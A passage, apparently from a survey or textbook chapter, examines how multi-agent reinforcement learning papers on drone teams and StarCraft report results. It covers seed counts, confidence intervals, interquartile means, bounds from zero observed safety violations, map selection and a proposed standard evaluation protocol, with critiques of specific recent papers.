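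The standard deviation in these calculations usually comes from a small pilot study. Colas and colleagues warn that an estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40 per cent too low. In one of their examples, that error would lead a researcher to plan seven runs per method when 17 were necessary. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers on drone teams use for the whole experiment.

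Testing on more maps raises the chance of a false positive. If two methods are equally good on all 14 StarCraft maps and a researcher tests each map separately at the 5 per cent level, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving about 0.36 per cent per map, but this makes real differences harder to detect.

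### When the calculation fails

The interval and sample-size formulas assume that the runs are independent and that their scores roughly follow a bell curve. The sample-size formula also assumes that both methods have the same, known spread. Researchers must fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* notes that some papers select the best few runs from several, which invalidates any interval calculated from those runs.

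Reporting the highest of several test scores causes a similar error, even with a single training run. If a team's true win rate stays at 80 per cent through 25 separate tests of 32 battles, its highest score will average about 93 per cent. The exaggeration is smaller in the original StarCraft results, each of which is the highest of about 25 medians, because the median of five runs varies less than a single run's score.

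Scores near 100 per cent don't fit the bell-shape assumption because they can fall much further than they can rise. Suppose five runs win 100, 100, 99, 98 and 88 per cent of their battles. The average is 97, and the formula gives an interval from about 91 to 103 per cent. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is unreliable too.

Training that sometimes collapses is a worse problem. Suppose that, on average, four runs in five end with a win rate of about 85 per cent and one ends at zero, so the long-run average is 68 per cent. A researcher who trains five teams has a 33 per cent chance of seeing no collapse. The scores will then cluster around 85, and the interval will be narrow and miss the long-run average. If one run does collapse and the scores are 90, 88, 85, 80 and 0, the formula gives an interval from 21 to 116 per cent.

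In that case, it is better to report the share of runs that collapsed separately from the scores of the others. Even then, one collapse in five runs is compatible with a true collapse rate from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. Colas and colleagues suspected a milder form of this problem in their own data, where the scores seemed to form two clusters. They advise using Welch's test with a significance level below 5 per cent and more runs than the formula gives.

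### Combining several tasks

Most papers test a method on several maps or tasks, which gives them more data than the number of seeds suggests. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how to use this extra data in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five single-agent methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs, treating each set as a separate published study.

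Researchers usually summarized results on this benchmark with the median score over the 26 games, which varied a great deal between sets of runs. For one pair of methods, the full data suggested the opposite ranking from the published one. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a median needs closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly believed to be enough. The median was also biased. For one method, the typical median from five runs differed from the median with 100 runs by about a third of the method's lead over a rival.

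They recommend the interquartile mean instead. To compute it, a researcher pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Scores on different scales need converting to a common scale first, but win rates already share one. Because the interquartile mean uses half of the scores, while the median depends on only the middle one or two, the interquartile mean needs fewer runs to detect a given improvement. It is also less sensitive than the ordinary mean to a single outlier.

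A stratified bootstrap then gives the confidence interval. With five runs on each of 14 maps, a computer randomly draws five runs from each map's five, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of the 70 scores. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means. The bootstrap is "stratified" because it resamples within each map, so every map keeps its weight in the sample.

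Agarwal and colleagues found that stratified bootstrap intervals were accurate with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were considering a single task, so the two recommendations don't conflict. There are only ten different ways to resample three runs of one task, and none can include a collapse that didn't occur in those runs. A paper with one drone task and five seeds should therefore use the t-based interval, while one with many tasks and at least ten seeds can use the stratified bootstrap.

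Colas and colleagues recommend significance tests, while Agarwal and colleagues prefer confidence intervals because a yes-or-no result hides the size of the effect. Reporting the interval is better because it shows both whether zero is a plausible difference and how large the difference might be.

*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), a paper from outside robotics, also reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, and it treats methods as clearly separated when their intervals do not overlap. This rule is conservative. In the example with five runs and a standard deviation of 10, the averages must be about 25 points apart before the two intervals stop overlapping, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once they are about 15 points apart. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the interval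 for the difference directly when two intervals overlap.

### Choosing a summary for drones

Agarwal and colleagues also propose the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On a set of 16 game-like tasks, they found that several published improvements scored only 50 to 70 per cent, where 50 per cent means no advantage. The measure ignores the size of each win, so a method that is always one point better scores 100 per cent.

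These summaries can favour different methods. The table compares two invented methods with five runs each on one task.

| Measure | Method A: 90, 88, 85, 80, 0 | Method B: 78, 77, 76, 75, 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.6 | 76.0 |
| Median | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| Interquartile mean (one run dropped at each end) | 84.3 | 76.0 |
| Share of runs above 79% | 80% | 0% |
| Share of runs above 70% | 80% | 100% |
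| Average shortfall below a target of 75% | 15.0 | 0.2 |

Method A beats method B in 20 of the 25 possible pairings of their runs, so the probability of improvement is 80 per cent. The median and the interquartile mean also favour A. Of the usual averages, only the mean reflects the failed run.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for safety scores. If one run in five produces a team that crashes constantly and the others never crash, the interquartile mean of the violation rate is zero. Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure to rank methods on games, where a bad run does little harm.

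Two of their other tools suit drones better. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each threshold, and the rows for 79 and 70 per cent are two points on such a plot. Method A's curve starts at 80 per cent and stays there until the threshold reaches the score of its weakest successful run, so the failed run is easy to see. Agarwal and colleagues call the shortfall in the last row the optimality gap. It gives no credit for exceeding the target, so high-scoring runs cannot make up for a failed one. With only five runs on one task, printing all five scores is simpler than using either tool.

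### What zero violations can prove

When a test contains no violations, the standard deviation is zero, and a paper may print "0 ± 0". This looks like certainty, but it only means that every episode had the same result. A better calculation finds the highest true rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no violations. After n clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

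If a swarm breaks no safety rule in 100 independent episodes, a researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its violation rate is below about 3 per cent. A swarm that broke a rule in 3 per cent of episodes would still have a clean record in about one in 20 such tests. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 clean episodes, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't help, because steps within an episode are not independent.

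The same formula applies to training runs. If five runs all yield safe policies, up to about 45 per cent of future runs could still yield unsafe ones. With three runs the bound is 63 per cent, and it takes 29 safe runs to bring it below 10 per cent. A researcher who tests five policies in 100 episodes each and sees no violations can reasonably pool the 500 episodes and claim a violation rate below 0.6 per cent for those five policies as a group. The pooled result is weak evidence about the training method, because even if 40 per cent of training runs produced a dangerous policy, five runs would all produce safe ones about 8 per cent of the time.

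Episodes must also be independent and resemble the conditions of interest. A hundred flights from the same starting positions in still air provide much less information than a hundred independent trials, and adding more of them can't give a bound for windy weather.

### What recent papers report

The table shows how four papers from 2025 report the evidence behind their main simulation results on safe or collision-free teams.

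| Paper | Training runs per method | Test episodes | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Def-MARL | 3 | 32 starting positions | one standard deviation |
| Choi and colleagues, Layered Safe MARL | not stated in the main text | 25 | ± without explanation |
| Du and colleagues, SS-MARL | not stated | 100 | none for the test scores |
| Huang and colleagues, reMARL | not stated | not stated | ± without explanation |

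Other recent papers give the number of seeds but rarely use more than five. In 2026, Adalat and colleagues, Shmueli and Shperberg, and the LaMaSafe team trained three policies per method, and Lee and colleagues and *MAGIC* used five. In maze tests the same year, Su and Aouf counted collisions over 20 episodes. Two episodes in the unseen maze ended in collision, a rate of 10 per cent, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 32 per cent.

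Def-MARL has the clearest reporting of the four papers in the table, but its three seeds still leave a lot of uncertainty. On one task its safety rate is 97.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5. If that standard deviation is between the three policies, the 95 per cent interval extends 3.7 points either way, which puts its upper end above 100 per cent. Some of the reported standard deviations are also doubtful. In a test of different safety buffers, those for the task cost are 0.035, 0.044, 0.540 and 0.061. The third probably has a misplaced decimal point, which readers could check if the paper listed the individual runs.

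Choi and colleagues don't say what their ± measures, but it appears to be variation between episodes, not between trained policies. With four drones and 25 episodes, DGPPO's goal rate is 96 ± 11.8 per cent, so four of the 100 drones missed their goals. If two of them missed in one episode and the other two in separate episodes, the standard deviation between episodes is 11.8. Choi and colleagues' own method had no near collisions in 25 episodes with eight drones, and they describe this as guaranteeing 100 per cent safety. But 25 clean episodes are consistent with a true near-collision rate as high as about 11 per cent of episodes. Any stronger claim has to rest on the mathematics of the safety filter, which covers only pairs of drones.

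The 100 test episodes in the SS-MARL paper are enough to keep episode error small. With three agents, SS-MARL had 2.06 collisions per episode and InforMARL had 3.93. If collisions occur independently, chance in the test flights would shift the difference by only about half a collision either way. It is unknown how much retraining with new seeds would change either figure. Du and colleagues also tested a version of SS-MARL in which the agents do not share a policy, and it had 3.90 collisions per episode, almost as many as InforMARL. That version differs in design as well as seed, but it shows how far retraining much the same method can move the score.

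Huang and colleagues report a reaction time of 0.006 ± 0.03 seconds for reMARL. A reaction time cannot be negative, so if the ± is a standard deviation, a few reactions must have taken far longer than the average. Those slow reactions matter more than the average for a drone that has to dodge. They also call safety "guaranteed" because the smallest recorded distances stayed above the collision threshold. More flights can lower the smallest distance but cannot raise it, so without the number of episodes the figure gives no bound on the collision rate.

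### When a few runs are enough

One serious defence of using few seeds is that training runs take a lot of computing time. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. A StarCraft run took 8 to 16 hours in the original experiments, so 63 runs of one method on one map would take 504 to 1,008 hours. A rule requiring that many runs would stop most university groups from publishing.

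This argument is weaker for fast drone simulators. In GzDRL, 63 runs of five million steps with 20 drones would take about 27 hours of simulation, plus learning time. Limited computing time also explains why a researcher has only three runs, but it doesn't make those runs more informative. Agarwal and colleagues accept that more runs are often infeasible, but they ask researchers to report intervals instead of single figures, even if that means more modest claims.

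A few training runs can establish a large effect. Five runs per method are usually enough to detect a gap of 20 points when the standard deviation is 10, and many claims about safety involve larger gaps. The same applies to test episodes, as the real flights of Def-MARL show. It succeeded in all 16 corridor flights, while the central planner that had to assign its own goals succeeded in none, which is enough to rank the two. The separate planners failed in six of 16 flights. If they were as good as Def-MARL, all six failures would come from the same method only about 2 per cent of the time. The central planner with assigned goals failed just twice. Two failures would both come from the same method about half the time even if the methods were equally good, so these flights cannot rank that planner against Def-MARL.

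Versions of the same method rarely differ by this much. Choi and colleagues' full method reached slightly more waypoints than a version without the crowding penalty in one scenario (2.42 against 2.33) and slightly fewer in another (2.71 against 2.78). Such small differences are the hardest to establish with a few runs, yet papers cite them as evidence that each component of a method is necessary.

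The third defence is that many tasks can make up for few seeds. Suppose two methods have five runs on each of 14 maps, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The interval for their average difference across all 14 is about ±3 points, compared with ±15 on a single map. Consistent results across tasks are also evidence. Def-MARL gave the best combination of safety and task cost on all eight of its simulated tasks. If it were only as good as a particular baseline and the tasks were independent, it would beat that baseline on all eight about once in 256 attempts.

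This defence holds for a claim about the average over those particular tasks, provided the researcher chose them in advance and tuned both methods with equal care. It does not establish which method is better on one map, and it helps little with rare failures. A training method that collapses in 10% of runs on one drone task will usually show no collapse in five runs, however many other tasks the paper includes.

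## Whether results from different papers can be compared

Different papers often report different win rates for the same method on the same StarCraft map. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that scores for QMIX, the method that appeared most often, varied widely on several maps.

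Gorsane and colleagues looked more closely at MMM2 and found that differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation in scores. But scores still differed between papers that matched on both, and on every other detail of method and testing they reported. The remaining variation probably comes from unreported choices. Even the number of copies of the game that run in parallel, or how quickly the agents stop exploring, can change a method's results considerably.

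QMIX's score varies between papers, so a new method can look good or bad depending on which score a researcher copies. Suppose the new method wins 85 per cent of battles, and two earlier papers give 70 and 88 per cent for QMIX. The new method is 15 points ahead by the first figure and 3 points behind by the second. The researcher can avoid this problem by training QMIX again with the same software as the new method, but the result then depends on how carefully they tune QMIX.

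The papers also left out much of the information needed to judge their scores. One third gave no measure of uncertainty, and many did not report how often the teams were tested or for how many episodes. About 40 per cent of the papers from 2021 had no ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, although ablations were becoming more common.

Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX's scores still varied between papers, except on easy maps such as 8m. The share of papers that reported the number of evaluation episodes fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 63 per cent in 2022. Singh and colleagues also found that 33.8 per cent of the older papers and 31 per cent of the newer ones apparently reported a measure of spread. However, Gorsane and colleagues had found that a third of papers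 did not report one, so these figures may be the shares that left it out. Either way, the reporting of spread hardly changed.

### Choosing the maps

SMAC has 23 maps, and the original comparison used 14 of them. No rule fixes which maps a paper must include, so a researcher can test a method on many and publish only the favourable results. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that the papers on six earlier methods used between 4 and 11 maps each, and it uses nearly 20 itself.

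Gorsane and colleagues showed how much the choice of maps can matter by reanalysing the original SMAC data, which has five runs per method. Across all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than VDN. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty (corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane, 3s_vs_5z and 2s_vs_1sc), QMIX no longer performed better, and VDN needed less experience to learn.

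In the original comparison, the ranking of VDN and QMIX depends on which maps are counted. On the six maps, VDN's win rate averages 59 per cent and QMIX's 58. Summed over all 14 maps, QMIX's win rates exceed VDN's by 166 percentage points, but 154 of those points come from MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and 2c_vs_64zg, none of which is among the six. Open-loop teams did well on all three, so QMIX's lead on the full set is weak evidence of better cooperation.

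A random choice of maps would rarely reverse the ranking. There are 3,003 ways to choose six of the 14 maps, and VDN has the higher average win rate in only 107 of them (less than 4 per cent). But a researcher who chooses maps after seeing the results could pick one of those 107 sets, and readers could not tell. Gorsane and colleagues therefore want the designers of each benchmark to name a minimum set of tasks that every paper must use.

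The set would need updating as methods improve. By 2021, the best published win rate was at or near 100 per cent on most of the 14 most popular maps, so those maps could no longer separate the leading methods.

### A standard procedure

Gorsane and colleagues propose default settings for training, testing and reporting.

| Step | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps for methods that reuse stored episodes; 20 million for methods that learn from fresh play |
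| Training runs | 10 |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final score | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training |
| Measures | return, plus the task's own measure, such as win rate |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals for each task; interquartile mean with stratified bootstrap intervals across tasks |
| Publication | all settings, code and raw results |

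Reporting the highest of several test scores, as the original SMAC comparison did, exaggerates a policy's performance. The separate final test removes this exaggeration. The researcher picks the policy with the best score and then tests it in 320 new battles, so any luck in the first score does not carry over.

Longer training gives methods such as MAPPO ten times as much experience as QMIX. Gorsane and colleagues argue that methods that learn from newly collected experience need more of it, and that the longer training usually doesn't take much more time with modern simulators. This is reasonable if computing time is the limit. On real drones, where every step takes flying time, the longer training would hide QMIX's main advantage, which is that it needs less experience.

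Under the protocol, researchers should also include the strongest published method of the same kind as a baseline, and tune every method with the same computing budget. They should use more than one environment, preferably including some that test whether a team can cope with new situations.

Gorsane and colleagues accept that the numerical settings will not suit every task. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), for example, robots earn a reward only for completed deliveries. With default settings, they learned nothing in 2 million steps, the training length the protocol suggests for QMIX. QMIX needed 20 to 30 million steps to learn.

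### Recent practice

Some recent papers come close to the protocol. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) trains every method with ten seeds for 20 million steps and tests it 61 times during training, with 32 episodes per test. Testing every 10,000 steps would instead take 2,000 tests and 64,000 episodes per run. The paper reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals over three groups of tasks, including SMAX. All the tasks run in JAX, which makes ten seeds much more practical than in the full StarCraft game.

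*Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) also uses ten seeds, with 100 episodes at each of 41 tests, and gives 95 per cent bootstrap intervals. It uses the highest average among the 41 tests as its score, instead of running the protocol's separate final test. Its significance test is stricter than intended because it repeatedly compares one randomly drawn run of each method, not the averages of ten runs. The difference between single runs varies much more than the difference between averages.

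Other papers use fewer seeds but analyse their results carefully. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) uses five training seeds and tests every policy on the same 200 starting situations, so no method gets an easier set by chance. In 56 of the 57 comparisons with paired intervals, the whole interval favours the new method. The paper also corrects its tests for the number of comparisons and limits its conclusions to those 200 situations rather than every task the agents might meet.

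*MARPO* (2025) is further from the protocol. It uses five seeds on StarCraft and three on simulated football, and measures spread with the standard deviation. Its final score is the average win rate over the last two million training steps. If a team's win rate rises steadily from 60 to 90 per cent over those steps, its score is 75 per cent, but testing the best policy would give about 90, so two papers could report different scores for the same training run.

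These examples are too few to show how common each practice is. But together with the papers from 2025 and 2026 that use three seeds or don't state how many they use, they show that the protocol has not become a general standard. This may be partly because the main benchmarks don't enforce an evaluation protocol. *CAMAR* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for steering teams of agents to their goals, notes that SMACv2 and SMAX come without one.

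### One method on drones and StarCraft

A preprint from June 2026 applies one new method to drones, StarCraft and cars at a road junction. The method is for agents that make discrete and continuous choices at the same time, such as picking a server from a list and setting a flying speed. It limits each update in a similar way to MACPO. It also gives the critic a formula for energy use and transmission delay, so the network only has to learn what the formula leaves out.

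In the main drone task, four drones fly at a fixed height over a 600-by-600-metre area and handle computing tasks for 20 users on the ground. The preprint reports ten training seeds for every method, which is more than most papers on drone teams use. The table gives some of its results. FACMAC, a method related to MADDPG, builds the team's value from separate values for each agent.

| Method | Reward | Energy violations | Coverage violations | "Total violations" |
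|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −5.41 | 18.7% | 12.3% | 31.0 |
| FACMAC | −5.07 | 15.1% | 9.7% | 24.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | −5.82 | 5.8% | 4.2% | 10.0 |
| MACPO | −5.61 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 5.9 |
| New method | −4.68 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.4 |

The two limits are an energy budget and a minimum coverage for the users. Neither concerns the distance between drones, so a team's drones could collide repeatedly without violating either limit.

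The total adds the two percentages, so one percentage point of lost coverage counts as much as one point of excess energy use. Two percentages can't add to more than 200, yet in a test with 32 drones the totals are 453 for MADDPG and 272 for FACMAC. Those figures must be a count or a sum over drones, and the preprint doesn't explain which. The preprint also gives a standard deviation for each method's reward but not for its violations, although its main safety claim is that violations fall.

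The abstract's claim of a 13.5 per cent improvement in reward over the strongest unconstrained baseline matches the gap to MADDPG, (5.41 − 4.68) / 5.41. But FACMAC is also unconstrained and did better than MADDPG, and the gap to FACMAC is 7.7 per cent, (5.07 − 4.68) / 5.07. Given the ten seeds and the standard deviations in the preprint, this smaller gain is still unlikely to be due to chance.

In the preprint's ablations, removing the built-in formula lowers the new method's reward to −5.12, slightly below FACMAC's. The baselines apparently had to learn energy use and delay from experience, so much of the new method's advantage in reward may come from extra knowledge of the task. Building in that knowledge is a legitimate way to improve a drone controller, but giving FACMAC's critic the same formula would be a better test of the learning algorithm.

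Some of the baselines also had to be adapted to a task they were not designed for. The preprint converts MADDPG's choices to a fixed list of actions. If the list allows five speeds, five headings and five ways of dividing the work, with three possible places to do the computing, each drone has 3 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 375 actions and still cannot choose a speed in between. When the preprint removes the mixed actions from its own method, the reward drops to −5.38, almost the same as MADDPG's. The change of format could therefore account for most of MADDPG's disadvantage in reward.

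In the ablations, the violation total is 1.8 without the formula and 2.4 without mixed actions, both still far below the baselines in the table. Replacing the safety part of the method with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier raises the total to 8.3, so the safety part seems to help the drones stay within their energy and coverage limits.

The StarCraft test modifies the game so that each unit can also shift its position by up to one grid unit. It covers the five maps that Samvelyan and colleagues called super hard, and the preprint gives the result for each map.

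| Map | MAPPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| corridor | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| MMM2 | 91.4% | 93.2% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| Average | 83.9% | 86.3% |

The new method leads on all five maps, but by an average of only 2.4 points, and the preprint reports win rates from five seeds without any measure of spread. The consistent lead is some evidence that the new method is better, since two equally good methods would rarely produce the same winner on every map. The evidence would be stronger if the preprint showed that MAPPO was tuned as carefully as the new method, but its table of alternative settings covers only the new method.

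The StarCraft results also include no data on violations of any kind, so they can show that a method with safety limits still wins battles, but they give no evidence that the method keeps a team safe. The win rates cannot be compared with ordinary SMAC scores, even though the maps have the same names, because the units have an extra action.

### A collision rate of zero

In the wireless-drone study from April 2026, Peng and colleagues' shielded method had no distance violations in testing, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MADQN often broke the distance rule. The drones move one metre at a time in one of four directions, or hover. If a move would bring a drone within 30 metres of another, the shield makes it hover instead and limits its transmissions.

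If it has exact positions, a shield like this can keep the collision rate at zero from the first training episode, before the policy has learned anything. Hovering also always works in this simulator, because a drone that moves in one-metre steps has no momentum, whereas a real drone would need room to brake. A collision rate of zero is therefore evidence that the shield works in the simulator, and only indirect evidence about the policy.

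MAPPO-Lagrangian and MADQN apparently flew without the shield, since it would have stopped their violations too. The comparison is therefore between one policy with a shield and two without. Peng and colleagues also trained their own method without a shield. It had collisions early in training and then learned to follow the distance rule, so the learning method accounts for some of the compliance. But the table of test results omits that version, which would have been the fairest comparison with the two baselines.

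The shield may also have affected how well the drones did their main job. In training, the data rate to the ground settled at about 55 megabits per second with the shield and 48 without it. Peng and colleagues suggest that the shield keeps the policy from wasting time on unsafe behaviour. If they are right, the baselines might also have learned faster with it.

A better experiment would train and test all three methods with and without the shield, then compare violations with it off and data rates with it on.

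Peng and colleagues also write that MAPPO-Lagrangian, the main baseline, has worse throughput than their method, but in their test results it delivers about 15 megabits per second more. Their tables give one figure per method, with no measure of spread. The paper lists the main settings, which helps anyone repeating the study. MAPPO-Lagrangian's learning rate is 15 times that of the new method, but different algorithms often need different rates, so this alone doesn't show unequal tuning. To judge the tuning, a reader would need to know how many settings Peng and colleagues tried for each method.

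### Why the same label can mean different tests

MAPPO-Lagrangian scores 10 for violations in both drone studies. In Peng and colleagues' study, this is the percentage of distance violations in testing. In the June preprint, it is the sum of the energy and coverage violations. The two scores can't be compared because they measure different things, and the studies may also have used different code for the method.

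Most of the difference between papers comes from environments that researchers built for a single study. If two papers each test a new method in their own environment, nobody can compare the methods without running one in the other's environment. That requires the researchers to publish their code and state every limit, but the preprint's description of its drone task omits the values of the energy budget and coverage minimum.

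Papers can also use the same name for different tasks. The 2025 study that counted the maps in earlier papers uses SMAC's map names for SMACv2 battles, which have random starting positions and, on some maps, random units. Its win rate for "MMM2" is therefore not comparable with one from the original MMM2. Robot Warehouse, a delivery task for teams of robots, also has versions with different rules. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the JAX version ends an episode as soon as two robots collide, while the original tries to resolve the conflict and continues. A method whose robots often collide could therefore do well in the original and fail in the JAX version.

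Unequal training and tuning also make comparisons within a paper less reliable. In the warehouse study, QMIX scored 3.25 after 20 to 30 million steps, while an improved version of independent PPO scored 0.38 after 5 million. The paper describes QMIX as 8.5 times better. Training length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an ordinary version of independent PPO scored 0.13 after 20 million steps. But the improved version trained for at most a quarter as many steps as QMIX, when the protocol would have given PPO ten times as many.

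Tuning can make a method look better through luck alone. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings of a new method with one training run each, and every setting is equally good. If the runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best one will typically score about 19 points above the average. A baseline run once with its default settings has no such advantage. The researcher can remove this effect by choosing the settings first and then training both methods again with new seeds. Both methods still need the same amount of tuning, because in practice some settings are better than others.

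Results for constrained methods are also hard to compare when the methods were trained under different cost limits. For example, one method might train with a limit of 5 and end with a reward of 100 and a cost of 4.8, while another trains with a limit of 1 and ends with a reward of 80 and a cost of 0.9. Both stay within their limits. To compare them, a researcher has to train both under the same limit, preferably at several values, and see which earns more reward at each.

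Some limits also differ in kind. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, object that the usual constrained methods limit only the discounted sum of costs and cannot ensure safety at all times. The June preprint includes their method as a baseline but defines its limits as discounted sums, the kind they criticised. Zhang and colleagues do the opposite and apply a rule of zero violations to methods built for average limits. Either comparison can be useful to someone who needs that kind of safety, but neither ranks the methods in general.

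### What a shared protocol would change

A protocol that fixes the maps, training runs and final tests would remove much of the freedom to choose favourable results. If researchers published their raw scores, others could recalculate the results under another rule. Gorsane and colleagues could do this only because SMAC's designers had released their raw scores. Running many methods in one framework can also correct earlier claims. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks* (2025) makes such a comparison over a wider range of tasks than usual and finds that methods described as state of the art can do worse than standard baselines.

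Running one method ten times on each of 14 maps would take 1,120 to 2,240 hours in the original StarCraft game, but ten runs per task would take much less time in the faster battle tasks and drone simulators.

Scores vary randomly even when papers use the same task and scoring program. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for automated cyber-defence, re-evaluated two trained defenders with four seeds each. It reproduced both published scores in the sense that they fell within its 95 per cent intervals. But each interval was about 20 points wide, while the top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. The intervals cover only repeated tests of existing defenders, and retraining them could add more variation.

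The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues would need safety rules for drone teams. It includes return and the task's own measure, but has no cost limit and no rule for counting violations. Its interquartile mean would also drop a single disastrous run. A drone version should fix the physics, the safety distance and what happens after a collision. Researchers should give every method the same cost limits and information, and make any filter available to the baselines too. If a baseline needs a different action set, they should also test the new method with that set.

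These rules would make a ranking more reliable without making the task more suitable. If every group used ten seeds on a map that open-loop teams can win, researchers would know precisely which method wins there but little about how well its agents respond to one another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about SMACv2, which tests whether a team can handle varied battles but is "still game-like, not physical".
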